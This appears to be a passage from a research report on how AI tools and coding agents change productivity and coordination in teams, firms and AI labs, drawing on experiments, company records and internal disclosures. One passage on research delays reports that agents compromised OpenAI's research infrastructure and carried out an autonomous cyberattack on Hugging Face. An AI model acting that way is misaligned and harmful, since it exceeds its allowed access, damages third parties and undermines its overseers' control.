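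Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding solution, which the researchers take as a sign that people and AI work especially well together. But a pair uses twice as many people as an individual working with AI. If two employees with AI worked separately, and each had a 7.7% chance of a top solution, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.923², or 14.8%, almost the same as the pair's 15.0%. The company would also have a second solution, though someone would still have to recognise the better one.

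Colleagues may be more useful than AI for judging which idea is best. Every participant or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, whereas people with AI did so about 37% of the time (random choice would succeed 20% of the time). However, AI improved the ideas enough to outweigh the poorer choices. The researchers suggest that AI tends to affirm what people propose, while a human partner is more likely to disagree.

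Individuals who used AI also produced longer solutions, averaging 886 words compared with 381 without it. The experiment did not count the time others would spend reading them, but in a company the extra reading could offset part of what the team saved by not pairing people.

The partners in this experiment worked together remotely for a day, and most hardly knew each other. An established pair might work together more easily, which would make the partner harder to replace. The experiment also stopped at the proposal. A researcher who helped shape an idea may need less explanation when building it later, whereas a commercial employee who worked alone with AI would still have to bring a researcher in. Working alone with AI might therefore postpone some of the coordination rather than avoid it. The researchers also cite a laboratory study in which AI was better than people at a task but made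 teams perform worse, because trust fell and coordination failed.

### Pairs of one person and one agent

The Procter & Gamble experiment compared finished work, while *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) recorded how people and AI divided the work. In October 2024, Ju and Aral randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent that ran on GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace, much as a human partner could.

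People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner but made 73% fewer edits to the text. The AI wrote 58% of the text, compared with the 50% that a human partner contributes on average. Messages to the AI were more often about the task, while human partners spent more of their messages on rapport and encouragement. Communication with an AI partner was therefore more like giving instructions. Dividing messages by output suggests that people in both kinds of team sent about six messages for each finished advertisement. This resembles the case in which coordination takes a fixed amount of time per unit of output, although typing an instruction may take less time than negotiating with a colleague.

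People with an AI partner each produced 50% more advertisements than people with a human partner. But teams of two people finished about 7.6 advertisements, while teams of one person and an AI finished about 5.8. Replacing one of the two people with AI therefore reduced the team's output by 24%.

Ju and Aral say that AI can partly substitute for a human collaborator, but they had no group of people working alone. If one person working alone would have finished 5.8 advertisements, the AI added nothing to output, and the whole difference came from what people lose by working with each other. Two people working separately would then have made 11.6, but pairs made only 7.6. If one person alone would have finished 3.8, pairing people did not reduce their output, and the AI raised output by half. The actual number for one person alone could be between 3.8 and 5.8 or outside that range.

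Some of the loss in human pairs may also have come from the rules of the task. Both people had to confirm each advertisement before submitting it, and the shared workspace held one advertisement at a time. The AI could not submit advertisements, so its partner presumably did not have to wait for a second approval. In an office, two colleagues could have worked on separate advertisements.

Human judges rated the text from teams with AI higher and the images lower. These differences largely cancelled out, and the two kinds of team got similar results when the researchers ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X. The advertisements made with AI were also more alike, which is a drawback for any group that wants its members to explore different ideas.

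In human pairs, people who devoted a larger share of their messages to social and emotional matters produced more advertisements. This association disappeared with an AI partner. Friendly messages may help people work together, which matters for attempts to cut down on conversation. But the researchers did not assign these messages at random, and pairs who were doing well may have had more time to be friendly.

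### Giving AI to whole teams

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, randomized access to AI among 148 teams of three rather than among individuals. Each team had 40 minutes to design a product: 15 to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 to review them. Some teams had an AI assistant only while searching, some only while selecting, and some throughout. Some had no assistant, and the rest had one while searching but were warned not to rely on it too much.

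Experts rated the work of teams that had AI during the search 0.83 standard deviations higher than the work of teams without AI. Teams that had the same assistant during selection, also for 15 minutes, did not do detectably better than teams without it. Teams that had it throughout did no better than teams that had it only during the search.

The researchers attribute this to when a team compares its ideas and discards most of them. AI enlarged the early group's pool from about four ideas to about 20, which teams then cut to fewer than three. The late group compared only about four ideas. When the AI then offered new ones, members had little time to compare them with the existing ones, so they tended to add them. Teams in the late group submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI.

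To see how much this can matter, suppose each idea is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and a team submits two. The best two of four ideas are worth 7.0 on average, and the best two of 20 are worth 9.3. If a team with four ideas submits the best two and adds a third without checking it, the third is worth 5 on average and lowers the mean to 6.3. The late groups in the experiment did no worse than the teams without AI, perhaps because the AI also helped them develop their proposals.

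Late additions may have made sense, because the instructions said that the number of proposals would count towards the score. If the judges had given even 0.1 extra points per proposal, the late groups would have scored higher than the teams without AI.

The assistant answered only the person who asked, and text it produced late was more likely to enter the submission almost unchanged without appearing in the team's chat. Each member could therefore add work without spending time on coordination, but the team lost the chance to reject it. A research group could have the same problem if members used AI to add experiments after the group had met to set its priorities.

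Because Huang and colleagues assigned whole teams, they could observe how AI affected a decision the members made together. But they did not compare teams with individuals, so the experiment does not show how much coordination reduced AI's benefit. The 40-minute task also left out most of the waiting that slows real projects.

### What assigning individuals leaves out

The Copilot trial compared people who had AI with people who did not, often at the same firm and sometimes in the same team. If Copilot let a team cut its weekly meeting from an hour to 30 minutes, everyone who attended would save half an hour, with or without a licence, and a comparison of the two groups would miss the gain. Dillon and colleagues tried to get around this by looking separately at workers with more licensed colleagues, and found no significant difference. But even in that group, an average of only 37% of close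 colleagues had Copilot, and the researchers acknowledge that their design may not have been able to detect effects on whole teams.

Assigning individuals can also lead researchers to overestimate the benefit of AI. Suppose each change to a shared codebase takes three hours to write and a colleague one hour to review. In a 40-hour week, each team member writes ten changes and reviews ten. AI then cuts the writing time to one hour, and the team still shares the reviewing equally.

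| Who has AI | Changes per person with AI | Changes per person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10 |
| Half of the team | 24 | 8 |
| Everyone | 20 | – |

When half of the team has AI, those members write three times as many changes as their colleagues, so an experiment would measure a speedup of 3. This is partly because everyone now spends 16 hours a week on reviews, which leaves the people without AI less time for their own work. When everyone has AI, output is only twice what it was at the start.

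Neither comparison includes what the team could gain by reorganising. If the members agreed that half of the changes no longer needed a human reviewer, each could write almost 27 a week, a speedup of 2.7. Whether that would be wise depends on how many mistakes the reviewers catch. One person with a licence cannot make that decision for the team, so an experiment that randomises individuals within a team cannot measure the gain.

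Experiments that assign whole teams can measure effects on coordination, but they are harder to run. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) describes the logistical cost of randomising teams or offices as extraordinary, and notes that the firms willing to bear it tend to be large. Such trials also have fewer units, since the 7,137 workers in the Copilot trial would make only about 890 teams of eight. Licences need not have been an obstacle, because each firm could buy up to 300, enough for 37 such teams. Records from companies that have adopted coding agents can cover whole teams more cheaply, but without random assignment.

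A trial that separated these effects would need at least three groups of teams. One would work without AI, another would use AI but keep its existing meetings and review rules, and the third would use AI and be free to change them. Comparing the first two would show how much of the individual speedup reached the team under its old routines, and comparing the last two would show what reorganising added. For research teams, the trial would probably have to last months, because a team that reviewed less might look faster until it had to repeat its experiments.

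## Company records after the adoption of coding agents

Software companies already record much of what their engineers do. Version control systems store each change to the code, issue trackers such as Jira store each task and the date someone finished it, and calendars store the meetings. Economists can use these records to follow work from the first line of code to the finished feature and see where a gain in individual speed gets lost. The pass-through is the share of that gain that appears in the output of the team or firm. If developers write 40% more code and their firm completes 10% more features, the pass-through is a quarter.

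Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Their August version covers about 300 million work events by 700,000 workers at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. Their November update extends the records to August 2026 and covers 445 million events but only 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) describes the updated results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

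### Comparing firms that adopted at different times

A firm that buys coding agents and then writes more code may have been growing anyway. Chen and Stratton addressed this with a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose firm A adopts agents in March and firm B in September. Between February and June, A goes from 100 commits a week to 130, while B goes from 100 to 110. B's increase is used to estimate how much A would have grown without agents, so the estimated effect is 20 commits a week. The design is staggered because firms adopt in different months, which allows many such comparisons and makes it less likely that a single event explains the result.

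The method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed the same path. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing is partly arbitrary, because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others. But a firm that plans to expand its product might also adopt AI sooner, and its growth would then look like an effect of AI.

The researchers also count a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers never use the tools. This lowers their estimates of the gains in both code and finished work, so it should distort the pass-through less than it distorts either estimate.

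### More code than finished work

AI assistants, which suggest code as a person types or answer questions in a chat, had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects. The earlier review figures in the table come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version.

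| Change after firms adopted agents | Records to March 2026 | Records to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed Jira issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper, commits rose by 20%. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of completed issues, which is a better measure of output than lines or commits because an issue counts as complete only once the code is in use. They also found no significant change in completed epics, which are whole projects or features.

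The November estimate of 13.7% is slightly above the apparent upper limit from the earlier records. Agents improved between March and August, and firms had five more months to learn how to use them, but the set of firms also changed, so it is unclear how much of the increase is real progress. In the November figures, the gain in completed issues was about 31% as large as the gain in lines of code and 38% as large as the gain in pull requests.

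Some of the gain may disappear because AI helps least with the work that needs the most coordination. Chen and Stratton classified about 17 million Jira issues for *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an earlier analysis of assistants rather than agents. AI helped most with tasks that consist mainly of coding and need little knowledge of the company, such as tidying existing code. Those tasks were less likely to need collaboration and made up 54% of a worker's tasks before AI. Adoption raised that share by one percentage point, so work that needs more coordination became a slightly smaller share of what engineers did.

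### Why review is a coordination cost

Chen and Stratton attribute the low pass-through of agents to code review, which takes a second person's time for every pull request. If each pull request took as long to review as it did before agents, the coordination cost per unit of output would be fixed, as in the earlier case.

Each pull request seems to have needed more review than before. According to Pipeline Mag, the share that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to 25%, although the average pull request did not get bigger. If a revised pull request is as likely to be sent back as a new one, the average number of review rounds per pull request would rise from 1.15 to 1.33. With 23% more pull requests, the total number of review rounds would rise by 43%.

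Firms responded by moving work from coding to review. Woodruff reports in the November version that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. Kumar and colleagues surveyed Microsoft developers, who spent 11% of their week writing new code and 5% reviewing code. If Woodruff's figures measure working time, a developer who divided a 40-hour week this way would roughly save an hour of writing and spend 52 more minutes reviewing.

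The same figures imply that each pull request took reviewers only about 6% more work, while the time to approval rose by 56%. Most of the delay must therefore be waiting, including the time reviewers wait for authors to make corrections. Waiting can rise much faster than workload when reviewers are already busy, as in the earlier example of a lead who receives three times as many requests.

A longer wait also leaves more changes open at once. The average number open equals the number submitted each day times the average number of days each one waits. If engineers used to submit ten changes a day and wait two days for approval, 20 would be open on average. With 35.7% more changes and a 56.1% longer wait, about 42 would be open. Any two open changes might conflict, and the number of possible pairs rises from 190 to 861. Most pairs will touch different parts of the code, but this is one way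 coordination could grow faster than output.

Companies cannot easily fix the problem by asking more people to review. In the November records, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes. The senior engineer looked at the junior's work about once a week.

### Volume, quality and the missing output

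In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes both how much code developers produce and how good it is, and the two affect a team differently. In the earlier example, AI cut the time to write a change from three hours to one, but output doubled rather than tripled because review still took an hour. If poorer drafts raised the review time to an hour and a half, output would be only 1.6 times what it was before AI. If review took three hours, there would be no gain in output.

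Pipeline Mag argues that the real problem must be quality, because reviewers asked for more changes to pull requests of the same size. It concludes that adding reviewers would not address the cause. More reviewing time would still help, but better drafts would help more, since they save both reviewers and authors time. Standards may also have risen while drafts got no worse. The junior engineer's company began to require senior approval for all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. A company can relax a rule like that once it trusts the tools more.

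Slow review alone cannot explain the gap between pull requests and completed issues. If engineers submit 14 changes a day and reviewers approve 14, the company finishes 14 a day whether each one waits two days or three. The delay slows the decision cycle, but it reduces output only when reviewers cannot keep up or people waste effort while waiting. The November figures imply 19% more pull requests per completed issue. Some of the extra ones may have fixed earlier mistakes, and engineers may have abandoned others or opened them for work that nobody had entered in Jira. A backlog could also explain part of the difference, but only if it kept growing.

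The modest gain in output is also roughly what one would expect if coding is a small part of the job. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at 25 to 35% of software development. A tool that made this part twice as fast would raise output by only 14 to 21% if every other task took as long as before. The modest gain is therefore weaker evidence for a review bottleneck than it seems, and the best evidence comes from the review records.

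### Whether completed issues measure output

Teams might put more work into each issue once coding gets easier, and a count of issues would then miss the gain. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue. The average prediction did not change, so the issues, as described, did not get larger on average. However, the same description can lead to a basic feature or a polished one, and a prediction based on it would miss the difference.

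The number of issues also depends on managers. If a product manager plans 20 tasks for every two-week period, the team cannot resolve 25, however fast it works. Developers may use the spare time to build internal tools or clean up old code, which could be useful but never appears as an issue. Both effects would make the pass-through look too low. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the November records, so there is no sign that extra defects cancelled out the extra output.

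If coordination costs were pushing firms towards smaller teams, headcount might also have fallen. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment by March 2026. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but the number of engineers could still have fallen by up to 13.8%.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company gave the developers commercial AI tools without spending limits, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to a typical case.

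The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests per developer rose by about 12% when developers first used AI, then kept rising as they gained experience. After about nine months of use, developers had doubled their output, though the estimate was closer to 1.5 times with stricter controls for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. The pull requests also got larger, and working more days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Studies that observe developers for only a few weeks after adoption would miss most of the increase.

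Each reviewer soon handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated tools came to review more of them than people did, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's records, reviewers became slower and asked for more changes. This company instead let review become lighter, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed and the number of follow-up fixes both stayed flat. The company seems to have avoided the bottleneck without obvious harm, although some design problems take longer than ten months to surface.

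Doubling pull requests amounts to much less than doubling useful output. The developers knew that management was counting pull requests, and He and colleagues had no measure of completed features. At the ratio in the November records from Jellyfish, doubling pull requests would correspond to about 38% more completed issues. The gains were also concentrated in newer parts of the codebase, with almost none in old parts, where fewer people may understand how the code fits together.

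### Open-source projects

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found an even steeper loss among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because developers with no recorded AI use in 2026 might be using it privately. The table shows how much activity rose for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work unattended.

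| Activity | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Pipeline Mag reports that in a later version, which covers more than 500,000 developers, commits were 3.4 times their old level and projects 1.8 times, while releases were still at 1.3 times.

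The researchers explain the pattern with a production chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If both inputs matter equally and equal 1 at the start, the output of a stage is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is what arrives from the previous stage and *H* is human effort. Doubling *X* alone raises *Y* by 21%. Even an unlimited *X* raises it by only 26%, while doubling both inputs doubles the output. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any weights give a ceiling. A firm can raise that ceiling by moving people to the slow stage, as the firms in the Jellyfish records did with review.

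Much of the drop in the table happens before a colleague needs to be involved. The increase shrinks from 17.3 times for lines of code to 2.5 times for pull requests, and a developer working alone would see most of that drop too. The further drop from pull requests to releases could reflect slow reviewers, but a release may also contain more features than it used to. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. This counts against the idea that developers were shipping much better software, though users may need longer to find it.

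A study of the code editor Cursor gives a clearer case of gains fading for reasons other than coordination. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The researchers estimate that these problems then slowed further work.

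The median project in that study had three contributors, so queues for review are unlikely to explain much of the slowdown. But messy code can raise coordination costs later, because colleagues need more explanation before they can work on it. Timing may explain part of the initial burst, if people tend to try a new editor when they are about to write a large feature. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, and the gains at the company that doubled its pull requests did not fade in the same way.

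### Surveys and automated review

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that Google's 2025 DORA survey of software delivery linked AI adoption to faster delivery but less stable software. Teams that accept lighter review could produce this pattern. In the Jellyfish records, however, bug reports stayed flat. The two sources may disagree because they measure different failures. The survey also cannot separate the effect of AI from other differences between organisations.

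Vendors that sell measurement or review tools report stronger evidence of a bottleneck, but they have a commercial interest in finding one. Faros AI, which reported much longer review times, also found that pull requests were 154% larger at teams with high AI adoption, whereas Chen and Stratton found no significant change in size. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, as Kerner (2026) notes in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written.

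Automated review could remove much of the bottleneck, but Chen and Stratton's records are a poor test of this. By March 2026 nearly 80% of the firms had used automated review tools, yet the tools had commented on only 10.8% of pull requests. Jellyfish tried one with 18 of its engineers and reported that their pull requests more than doubled. The engineers shipped their code differently rather than writing more of it, so the number of pull requests is a poor measure of how much more work they finished.

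If coding keeps getting faster, output could depend heavily on whether review speeds up too. In Chen and Stratton's simulation up to 2031, output rose by 57.8% and then levelled off if review stayed at its current pace, but rose by 341.4% if review sped up as quickly as coding. Woodruff worries that companies will respond to such figures by approving more changes without anyone understanding them. Shorter approval times would not show whether automated review was as careful as a colleague's, so a company would have to track defects and finished features for many months to find out.

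## Reports from AI research organisations

Companies that develop AI also do research, and their staff can use models that nobody outside has. Their disclosures come closest to showing how much AI speeds up a research team, but each company chooses what to publish, and outsiders can rarely check it. Some of the figures come from logs of what people and agents did, while others are employees' estimates of how much less they would have achieved without AI. Software firms can count finished features as output, but a log of a research team's experiments can show only that it ran more of them, not that it learned more. Employees can take learning into account in their estimates, but they have to imagine what they would have achieved in a month without AI.

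### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher in the company's research organisation made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

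OpenAI also found that in mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 hours per person per day, or roughly one agent running day and night for each member of staff.

This figure measures running time rather than output, so six hours an agent spends on a failed approach count as much as six hours spent on a successful one. Even if an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's, the organisation would have gained 3.1 extra workers per person, a parallel gain of 4.1. With λ = 0.7, that would be equivalent to the same staff working 2.7 times as fast.

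The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also rose during 2026, and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with the adoption of Codex, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may account for only part of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

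### Deciding and communicating

OpenAI classified the agents' output by research task, using a list from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its descriptions are too broad to show which parts of AI research AI can do. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six phases.

| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
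| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training runs, evaluations, hardware and serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, use of released models and outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

The list separates deciding from communicating, unlike most records of coordination. A calendar, for example, shows one hour for a meeting in which a group reports its results and then chooses the next experiment. If agents wrote the status reports, the meeting might take half as long, but a group that met weekly would still have to wait for the next meeting to choose.

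Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (little or no human involvement), and it calls these ratings quite subjective. It adds that some communication may disappear without anyone automating it. AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can share them with each other another way.

At OpenAI, most of the agents' output in January was research and infrastructure code. Every category had grown by August, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

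However, this measure understates the importance of planning because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text a model produces. An agent might use 100 words to recommend dropping a project and then write 10,000 words of code for its replacement. Planning would be about 1% of its output, even though the recommendation determined the rest.

OpenAI's classification covers only what the agents produced. The hours people spend on each phase would be more informative, since they would show whether deciding and communicating take up more of the week as agents take over building. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers divide their time.

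### Fewer questions for colleagues

Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. OpenAI also found that new posts had declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people.

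This is fairly direct evidence that agents can replace some communication between colleagues, including the search for the right expert, which Herbsleb and Mockus suspected of slowing work at Lucent. When an agent answers the question, the expert is also free to do other work.

Researchers may have asked fewer questions for other reasons, such as more reliable infrastructure or a switch to private messages. The office hours example is an anecdote, and OpenAI gives no estimate of the time saved. The questions were mostly about getting experiments to run, where an agent can test its answer. An agent is less likely to settle whether an experiment is worth running, especially if colleagues disagree.

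Asking colleagues for help can also have benefits beyond the answer. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, an employee says that work used to run on small favours, such as help with a script, which made colleagues more aware of one another. The employee finds Claude, Anthropic's AI model, faster, but describes each request to it as "a lost bid for human collaboration". This is one person's impression, but it matters for coordination. Cataldo and Herbsleb found that coordination needs keep changing, and colleagues who no longer ask each other for help may take longer to notice when their work starts to overlap.

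### Decisions that hold up research

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, then used much less computing power while teams adapted their work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some training in response to an autonomous cyberattack by its AI on the company Hugging Face.

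On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that a model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs (the processors used for training) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and total use fell by only about 2%.

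A decision by the organisation determined how fast Astra progressed, however quickly individual researchers could work. In the same month, the number of experiments per experimenter reached a record, and there were 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Measures of individual activity can therefore be high while an important project is waiting for permission or for a secure place to run.

OpenAI responded like a researcher who switches to a second project while waiting for a decision on the first. The GPUs stayed in use, but the company maintained its overall progress only if the other work was equally valuable, which GPU allocation cannot show. The time lost on Astra was not necessarily wasted either, since the restrictions were meant to prevent harm and most of the Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the safety and security improvements.

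Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that, as of August, Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model. The company was not slowing development broadly.

### METR's survey of speed and value

OpenAI's logs don't show what its researchers would have achieved without agents. Between February and April 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked 349 technical workers to compare their work with and without AI. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

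METR gives an example of how speed and value can differ. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so AI seems to have made the academic 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would probably not have made the website without AI, and the research has hardly benefited. In an earlier study of staff at Anthropic, 8.6% of tasks done with Claude Code fixed minor annoyances that people would typically have put off.

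The gap between speed and value is not a measure of coordination costs, because although reviews and waiting may contribute to it, so do tasks that people take on only because AI has made them easy.

Two of METR's questions come closer to separating serial gains from parallel ones. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected the second number to be larger, because several people have to divide the work and coordinate, but the answers did not clearly show this.

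This does not rule out a penalty for working in parallel, because the expected difference is small at gains of this size. With λ = 0.7, someone who would have needed two months alone would need 2.7 copies, and someone who would have needed 1.4 months would need 1.6. People who answer in round numbers could easily miss that difference. METR also asked about the fraction of value, intending the answers to match those about months. They differed noticeably, so the wording of a question may change the answers as much as a real parallelisation penalty would.

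Some respondents may also have had work that is easy to divide. An academic with three separate papers could give each one to a different copy. A penalty would be easier to detect among people working on a single large system, and at gains of five or ten times.

The survey's sample may also be skewed, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with unusual views about AI may have been more willing to take part. METR's own staff, who responded at a much higher rate, reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they remembered the organisation's early 2025 experiment, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by 40 percentage points on average. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

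METR (2026) also estimated time savings for seven of its technical staff from transcripts of their work with Claude Code in January. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they used it for. The method does not rely on staff to judge their own speed, but it leaves out everything they did without Claude Code, and the author believes their true productivity gains were substantially lower.

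Even an accurate estimate for each person would miss part of the effect on a team. METR notes that its measure of value leaves out both changes in how an organisation works and research that agents do autonomously. It recommends asking managers about their employees' gains, since managers are closer to the decisions about what AI tools are worth.

### Anthropic's fourfold gain

The best-known estimate from inside an AI company concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally without releasing it publicly. In the model's April 2026 system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that technical staff put their productivity gain at about 4 times compared with having no AI, though answers varied widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll of 130 employees in which the median respondent also reported about 4 times as much output. The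 question was about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the low-value extras that inflate estimates of speed.

Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than respondents reported, because many may not have thought carefully about the question. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also says human code review became a new bottleneck as more code moved around the organisation.

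Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on serial and parallel gains, argued that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the figure of 4 meant. It might be a serial gain, which would cover meetings as well as coding, or it might mean only that the tasks people now do would take four times as long without AI. Greenblatt thought a serial gain of 4 was very unlikely, and guessed about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering. He said his confidence was low, and his figures, like the staff estimates, are not measurements.

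The two estimates could both be right if they refer to different things. If AI made people four times faster at just under half of their work and didn't speed up the rest, it would multiply their overall output by about 1.55. But coordination would probably account for only part of the work that AI didn't speed up. In the earlier example, with 30 hours of solo work and 10 of coordination, making solo work four times faster would still multiply output by 2.3 if each unit took a fixed amount of coordination. For the overall figure to be as low as 1.55, there would also have to be solo tasks that AI barely speeds up, or researchers would have to be overestimating how much it helps.

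Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it. He would also rather survey employees who have studied the different meanings of productivity than a representative sample, ideally with a third party running the survey. These employees might answer more carefully, but people with a detailed view of AI forecasting may be less typical in how they use AI.

### From staff productivity to research progress

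Anthropic estimated that, despite a fourfold gain in staff productivity, its overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, partly because researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It said that doubling the pace through staff productivity alone would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed.

If progress is proportional to a power of the productivity gain, and a 40-fold gain doubles progress, the exponent is about 0.19. The table compares this with Greenblatt's formula, which assumes a serial gain.

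| Productivity gain | Speedup implied by Anthropic's statement | Speedup by Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 times | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 40 times | 2.0 | 5.4 |

The last figure is less reliable because Greenblatt trusts his formula only for gains of less than about 30 times, but he is confident that a serial gain of 40 times would much more than double progress. He suggests that Anthropic may have meant a survey answer of 40 rather than a true serial gain of 40. If employees' answers overstate the serial gain, the two views are closer than the table suggests. Neither calculation measures coordination separately, so a company could not use either to find out how much meetings and reviews slow its research.

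Anthropic also found that its models had improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on where it divided the two periods. It measured this with an index that combines many benchmarks. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Unlike the measured speed-up, this explanation relies on the interviewees' accounts and on details that Anthropic did not publish.

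The company also argued that any earlier help would have come from weaker models, not Mythos Preview. Greenblatt replied that if weaker models had produced a large acceleration, a stronger model should produce a larger one.

In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. An estimate of how long the model's part would have taken by hand would leave out the work of choosing that approach.

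Anthropic's smaller surveys provide even less evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and criticised a survey of 16 employees for its framing and small sample. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR warned that AI could substantially accelerate research well before it could automate all of it. By August, Anthropic considered its internal research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

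### Meetings, priorities and team size

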